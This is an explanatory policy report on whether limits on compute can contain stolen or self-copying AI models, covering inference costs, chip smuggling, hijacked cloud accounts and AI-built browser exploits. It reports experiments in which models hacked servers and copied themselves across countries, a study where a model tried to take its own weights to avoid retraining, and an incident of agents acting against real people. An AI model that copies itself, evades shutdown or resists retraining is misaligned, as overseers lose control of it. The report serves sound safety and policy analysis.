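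Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and DeepMind repeatedly trained it to pick the same moves without searching. After 40 days it was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so it could play at a professional level using the weights alone. Ord was unsure whether language models could improve as much this way, and in October 2025 he knew of no company that had done so.

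Developers have since used other kinds of training to build large gains into the weights. Z.ai credited every improvement in GLM-5.3 to further training of the same base model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. Its file is the same size as K3's and it runs on the same kind of server, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the chip-rental company Spheron. Anyone with enough hardware to run K3 in July could therefore run a better model in November without buying more hardware.

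But compute at the time of use matters too. In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of a model's token budget raised its success rate by about the same amount, so a small improvement on a hard task can be very expensive. The budgets AISI used were modest, though. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Ord's premise therefore seems half right for 2026. Models do better when they can compute for longer, but developers are also making more capable models that need no more hardware than earlier ones.

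### The smallest machine that can run a copy

K3's published file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. It would take up 1.4 at 4 bits per parameter, but Moonshot left some of the weights at 16 bits. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which fit in one server, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the makers of a widely used program for running models, describes K3 as barely fitting on such a server, since the memory must also hold the conversations. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips are also enough, but Nvidia's slightly older B200 has less memory, so K3 needs at least 16 of them. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, which makes more sense for a company with many customers.

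K3 is fast for its size because it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. On 16 GB300 chips, the vLLM team generated 118 tokens, or nearly 90 words, a second for a single user. Adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check raised the speed to 370 tokens a second.

Giving one user a whole server is wasteful, though. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why, with a calculation for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For every token, the chips have to read 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. One such reading serves everyone who is using the rack at that moment. If B people each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the rack needs about

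t = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

A rack takes about 870 milliseconds to handle one request and about 1,300 milliseconds to handle 870 requests together, so it does 870 times the work in about one and a half times the time. After correcting for the inefficiency of real hardware, Epoch AI estimates that a rack can produce about 400,000 tokens a second.

A large operator pays very little for each user, while someone running a copy alone pays for chips that sit mostly idle. If the model is public, a small user can avoid this by buying answers from a host with many customers. A thief who wants to keep a stolen model secret has to run it alone, and must either pay for the idle chips or find enough work to fill them.

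### One agent, a thousand agents, a million agents

Here, an agent is one session of a model working without a break, for example on a programming project. If it writes 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, it produces about 3 million tokens a day.

Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend $300 a day on AI. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 25 million output tokens from the open-weight Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7, which is $12 or $60 per million. At those prices, an agent costs about $36 a day with Kimi and $180 with Claude. Both prices include the provider's profit, so someone who keeps their own chips busy would pay less.

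The number of chips is harder to estimate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test in which simulated agents work through real programming tasks, with pauses while their tools run, until the hardware can't keep up. The hardware news site Wccftech reports that one GB300 chip could run 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, while Nvidia's older H200 could run 1.4. Wccftech doesn't specify whether its figures are for agents running at 20 or 60 tokens a second, the two speeds for which Nvidia gives results. At these rates, a million agents would need about 17,400 GB300 chips or more than 700,000 H200s.

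The strongest closed models would need 11 to 57 times as many chips per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on estimates in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). The paper estimates that all the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. With today's most capable models, agents running on those chips would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so this is equivalent to 33 million to 167 million agents.

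| Agents working all day | Cost per day at Kimi K2.6 prices | Cost per day at Claude Opus 4.7 prices | GB300 chips with DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 chips with a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | $180 | One mostly idle server | At least one server |
| 1,000 | $36,000 | $180,000 | About 18 | 200 to 1,000 |
| 1 million | $36 million | $180 million | About 17,400 | 200,000 to 1 million |

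These figures are rough, but Epoch AI's separate calculation supports the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It implies that a million agents running Kimi K2.6, each handling 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 it writes, would need about 20,000 chips. If each handled 128,000 input tokens instead, they would need about 240,000 chips. The amount of input an agent must handle can therefore matter as much as which model it runs. K3 is nearly three times the size of K2.6 and would probably need more chips for the same work.

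### How fast the cost falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls to a thirteenth every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Better chips account for only part of this decline, because the price of compute falls six times more slowly.

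Falling costs also make older abilities available on ordinary hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, were as good as the strongest models of any kind from six to 12 months before. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA, the advanced science test, in December 2024. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they fit easily on the card. Here too, tuning models to popular tests may make the lag look shorter than it is.

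The comparison ends in August 2025, so the lag for a single card may have changed since then. For the best open-weight model of any size, Raschka's figure for the lag in early December 2026 was 93 days, but that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs a server with eight of the largest chips.

Ord's argument is weaker when someone wants a fixed ability, such as breaking into a particular kind of software, because the cost of the computation falls every year, however much the ability needs when it first appears. A thief who can at first afford to use the ability on only a few questions may be able to afford routine use a year or two later.

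In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that how fast AI prices fall depends on how they are measured. Zhu collected more than 21,000 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Prices fell by about 10 per cent a year when Zhu followed each model over time, as statistical agencies do with software, and by about half after adjusting for the quality of the models. But the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens per task.

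Zhu's adjustment for quality also depends heavily on which tests it includes. Removing tests that may have leaked into training data barely affected the ranking of the models but substantially changed the estimated yearly fall in prices.

Both studies can be right. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model with a fixed ability, which is closest to the position of someone who needs a model just good enough to do harm. Zhu looks at what buyers pay as they move to newer models that think for longer. A government or company that wants to keep up with the strongest models is closer to that position, and it has to keep buying compute. Ord's argument therefore applies better to competitors at the frontier than to small groups with one dangerous goal.

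### Advice for one person

Someone who wants advice needs very little compute. A long series of conversations might produce 100,000 tokens of answers, which would cost about $1.20 at Kimi K2.6's prices. Even with a thousand times as much computation, as in Ord's exception, the answers would cost about $1,200.

Ord notes, however, that more thinking helps most when someone can check the answer objectively, as with a proof or a computer program. A model can try a thousand versions of a program and keep the one that runs, but it can't carry out laboratory experiments by thinking longer. Extra computation also can't fully make up for knowledge the model never learned. Ord's exception may therefore apply less to biological weapons, his own example, than to hacking.

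Compute controls can't stop this kind of use, because they would have to reach everyone who can afford a gaming card or a few dollars' worth of answers from a model. An older model would also work if it knows enough. A user succeeds only if a model that knows the answer is available and doesn't refuse, and both conditions depend on the developer's decisions before release.

### Hacking campaigns

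The best evidence on the cost of an attack comes from the experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code some time before it sends them to the browser's roughly 200 million users, so an attacker can work out the flaw behind a fix and exploit it in the meantime.

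The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours to find an attack, using only what was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack was a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

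An attack cost about $1,000 in compute, not counting preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment for the model. A real attacker would have to pay for some of that too, though not for every new version. The experiments with Google's Chrome browser also cost around $100,000, but the model never succeeded. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27.

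Attacking every weekly Firefox release for a year would cost $52,000 at $1,000 each, less than a skilled engineer's salary in many countries. The researchers behaved like an attacker and no provider's safeguards stopped them, although they did tell the model that the work was a security exercise.

Finding a flaw can be much cheaper than turning it into an attack. The security company Xint tested whether commercially available models could find a serious flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that was not in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model from eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for about $4. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits from alarming figures, but these figures fit the general fall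 in prices.

Security researcher Sean Heelan expects the number of attacks to depend on compute. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026), he argued that the number of tokens a state or group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, would soon limit its ability to break into networks. He presented this as something to prepare for, not as a certainty.

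If Heelan is right, compute controls could limit how many targets an attacker can work on but would protect any one target much less. An attacker who loses nine tenths of their chips can attack a tenth as many targets with the same effort on each, or the same number with a tenth of the effort on each. In AISI's tests, success rises with the logarithm of the budget, so a tenfold cut in effort loses only the gain from three or four doublings. An attacker who cares about only one target, such as a particular power company, will use all their remaining chips on it.

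Running a copied model also takes little compute. A thousand agents on an open-weight model like DeepSeek V4 Pro need fewer chips than many universities own, and an agent that attacks software looks much like one that repairs it. Compute controls might slow a criminal group that wants to attack everyone at once, or a state with very ambitious plans and few chips, but they can't reliably prevent a single attack that costs $1,000.

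### A workforce of AI researchers

Dario Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI workers that could do research as well as the best people. A thief with enough chips could use a stolen model this way, for instance to develop better AI models. Ord's argument is strongest here because the work needs a lot of compute continuously.

A million agents on a leading closed model would need 200,000 to a million GB300 chips. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips ran about 61,400 agents per megawatt, so a million of those agents would need 16 megawatts. At the same power per chip, a million agents on the closed model would need about 190 to 930 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the data centre. That is the output of a power station, and too much for anyone to rent under a false name.

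Few organisations own enough chips to run a million agents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. The whole stock was therefore equivalent to about 8.5 million such chips, and Chinese companies owned 5 per cent of it, or roughly 425,000. A million agents would need about half that number on the lower estimate and more than twice that number on the higher one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that about 10 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 went to China and 72 per cent to the United States. A 10 per cent share would give China twice as many chips, but the agents would still need a quarter of them on the lower estimate and more than all of them on the higher one.

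AI researchers also need compute for their experiments, which would have to run on the compute left over from running the researchers themselves. So a country that stole a leading model could have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

Export controls on chips can limit this use, but only slowly. Such a workforce is also harder to find because, as Ord points out, inference can be spread over many sites instead of running in one enormous building. But buying hundreds of thousands of chips is still hard to hide.

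The controls would do less against a smaller team of agents. A thousand agents on a leading closed model need 200 to 1,000 chips, which many companies already have. If the agents were as good as the best human researchers, a thousand of them could be very valuable to a developer that is a year behind. A million agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro would use about 4 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, though they would be less capable than agents on a leading closed model.

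The limit will also loosen as computing capacity grows. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens the world can produce with a model of fixed size to grow 3.4 times a year. If a country's share of the world's chips stays the same, a workforce that would use all of the country's compute today would use less than a third of it a year later, even if the model became no more efficient.

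## Denying compute to thieves and to a model that runs its own copies

Once copies of a dangerous model can no longer be recovered, the only thing left to control is the computers that could run them. How well this works depends on who has a copy. A state can run the model in its own data centres, criminals can run it on stolen computing capacity, and a capable enough model might find computers for itself.

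### Chips that reach China anyway

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had still brought in as much compute as 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled compute would exceed what China bought legally or made itself.

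Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted the doubtful allegations, then scaled up the total by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to handle, which gave about 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but the detection rate is a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

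An earlier count by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy. Selling such chips is not illegal inside China, which is partly why researchers can count the sellers.

Running the previous section's million AI researchers on a leading closed model would take 200,000 to a million of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the smuggled chips is equivalent to roughly 250,000 GB300s. Adding the chips that Chinese companies are known to own would give China the equivalent of nearly 700,000, enough for the workforce on all but the higher estimates. This total excludes chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent.

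### Prosecutions and location checks

American prosecutors have brought larger cases in 2026. In March they announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme (Fortune, 2026). According to the indictment, as reported by Epoch AI, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, so they had probably been running for most of a year before the arrest. In a smaller case, prosecutors say two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, and shipped 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments.

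Stopping one supplier does not end the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that these chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

Checking where chips end up is difficult even for their maker. According to Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though under Epoch AI's model it is also possible that none did.

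American lawmakers and researchers have proposed that chips should prove their location. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a built-in key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Malaysia could answer a nearby server within a few milliseconds, but the round trip to a chip in Guangdong, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25.

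A location check would have revealed the 50,000 missing chips much sooner. But it would not recover them, and it does not show which model a chip is running. It would also miss chips already sold without the function. Location checks could therefore slow a state that wants to run a large number of copies, but not one that needs only a few hundred chips to run a smaller number.

### Hijacked capacity

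Criminals can use other people's chips instead of smuggling their own. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on November 2, 2026, describes a growing trade in stolen access to large language models. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated cases in 2026 in finance, retail, technology and transport. The thieves steal a password or an access key, get into the victim's cloud account and use AI models at the victim's expense. In several cases the victim had never switched on the AI services that appeared on its bill.

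*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. At the prices in the previous section, $100,000 buys a day's work from about 2,800 agents running Kimi K2.6, or about 550 running Claude Opus 4.7.

Much of the stolen access is for resale. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes gateways, known as "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys and sell access to other criminals. One service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and shifted almost $1 million of the cost to a single company. In another case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. 杨 counts the October break-ins at Fireworks as an attack of this kind.

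Most of these customers are buying answers from hosted models, so the provider can still refuse dangerous requests and cut off a stolen key. Muncaster reports that attackers also use victims' accounts to get direct access to chips. They can load any model onto those chips, including a copied one, and no provider screens their requests.

Requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities does little to stop the use of stolen accounts, because those accounts belong to honest companies that have already passed the check. Controls set by the account's owner work better. Google recommends spending caps, per-model quotas and phishing-resistant logins, and advises companies to treat any unexplained activation of AI services as a critical incident. A cap of a few thousand dollars a day would have prevented the million-dollar bills, but it would not prevent every attack, since the compute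 for one of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000.

### Tests of whether a model can copy itself

A model might also spread without a human holding its weights. METR called this rogue replication in 2024, when it described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into steps. The agent has to obtain new computing power and install a working copy of itself there, and the copy has to do the same with no human involved. The agent can download the weights if they are public, but if they are secret it must first get them out of the developer's data centre.

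AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives test results since 2023 on 11 tasks that cover parts of this process, including passing financial services' identity checks and buying compute from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

The models AISI tested were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought that models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The result still weakens the case for relying on customer checks, because a model that can pass an identity check can rent chips like any other customer.

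In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with the non-profit Palisade Research, went further and tested the whole sequence. They gave each model a deliberately vulnerable server to break into and counted how often it left behind a second model that answered questions. The table shows the results with and without the runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
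|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5 instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, ran on a single chip that Air and colleagues rented for one or two dollars an hour.

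In a further experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy then copied itself to one in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, on servers the researchers had prepared. Such chains are far from certain to continue. When the researchers tested the larger Qwen model one link at a time, the second link succeeded in 9 per cent of runs and the third in 6 per cent, again excluding refusals.

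The servers were also much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the instructions gave the agent the server's address. Each also had chips that could run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

That obstacle may not last. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete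 the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

### Would a model try?

Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to provoke it, but AISI has seen none do so spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a study by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 per cent.

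A person can also tell a model to spread, as the researchers did. The Qwen models often refused, but inconsistently, and anyone with the weights can train them not to refuse. In the near future, a model seems more likely to start spreading because a human deliberately released it, since that requires no change in what models pursue on their own.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for ASL-3 protections, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved it to a category of abilities that the company researches but that no longer delay a release.

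### How fast copies could spread

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before someone removes it. A simple formula, borrowed from the study of epidemics, gives that number:

R = a × s × L

where *a* is the number of attempts a copy makes per day, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* is the number of days the copy survives. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

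In tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A copy that made 24 attempts a day and succeeded 6 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in their chain tests, would need to survive about 17 hours to replace itself on average. Air and colleagues cite a Mandiant figure of ten days for the median time a company takes to detect an intruder. A copy that survived that long would make about 14 others on average.

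The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that every copy finds a new vulnerable server every hour. As the easy targets run out, *a* falls and growth stops. But the formula still shows why defenders need to act quickly. If they removed each copy within an hour, the population would shrink even if half of all attempts succeeded.

Replication across household devices would be slower. Zhou and Freeman expect a population to take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two, if there were enough vulnerable devices. Those copies would be small models on weak hardware, so a million of them would do far less work than the million agents in the previous section. They would still be very hard to remove, because no company manages the devices and their owners rarely check what is running on them.

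Compute controls work better against thieves than against a model that runs its own copies. A cloud company can look for signs of replication, such as large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scanning. Air and colleagues warn that these are also routine in AI work, and that their agents moved and installed the models in a different way each time. Export controls and customer checks wouldn't affect a copy running on a TV box.

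### Emergency shutdowns

Stopping agents is fairly easy when one organisation runs them and notices quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on July 28, 2026, its staff noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI had taken a week that month to connect an attack with its own models. In both cases the agents ran on computers that their operator could switch off.

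If copies of a model spread over other people's computers, governments would have to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how American officials might respond. About 50 people, including current and former officials, played members of the National Security Council. The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading worldwide.

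The participants' first difficulty was that they didn't know who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so their first priority was to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting critical infrastructure.

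Participants also had no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They didn't know which equipment was most at risk, or whether the government could switch off some of it without switching off everything. The government would have to get much of the information from private owners and much of the AI expertise from AI companies. Some thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so widely. The exercises are better evidence about American preparedness than about rogue AI, because the scenario assumed the agents' abilities.

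*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three much more drastic options that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly: a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools sent against the rogue system, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Such a pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that damages electronics over a wide area. The table compares the main options by what each would leave behind.

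| Measure | What it could stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating data centres | Spread from and to those sites | Copies everywhere else |
| Cutting power to an area | Most computing there | Sites with generators, and weights stored on disk |
| Global internet shutdown | Spread and contact between copies | Copies already running, while defenders lose their own communications |
| Specialised AI tools | Copies they can find and disable | Copies that are offline or well hidden |
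| Electromagnetic pulse | Unprotected electronics over a wide area | Shielded machines and copies in other regions |

The pulse and the internet shutdown have the widest reach of the options, but they would do enormous harm. Without power or communications, hospitals, water systems and food deliveries would fail, and people would die. A government would have to be nearly certain that the alternative was worse, and it would have to decide while still unsure of the cause. Isolating data centres would do far less harm, but it works only if someone finds the copies before they have spread beyond a few sites.

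Countries would have to act together as well as quickly. The Palisade chain crossed three borders in less than three hours. American firms own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government could isolate much of the large-scale capacity alone. But a single copy of a small model needs only one server and could keep running in any country that didn't take part. China's cooperation would matter most, though a government that runs data centres on smuggled chips has a reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

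### One surviving copy

Even if an emergency shutdown stopped every running copy, the weights could still be stored on a drive somewhere. A stored copy needs no electricity and sends no signals, so nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. Anyone who found a surviving copy could run the model again once they had the chips.

Limits on compute would therefore have to last as long as any copy might exist, which in practice means indefinitely. They would also have to get stricter. A limit that allows gaming cards but not servers with eight large chips would stop most people from running a model the size of Kimi K3 today. As chips get cheaper and people distil copies into smaller models, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, until it covered ordinary computers. Each reduction would affect more people who have nothing to do with the dangerous model.

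A temporary limit on compute may be enough if defenders can use the time to make the copy less dangerous. Every flaw they repair, in Firefox or any other software, is one that an old hacking model can no longer exploit. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way. Protection against the pathogen would have to come from vaccines, tests and better ventilation, which take far longer to provide than a software update.
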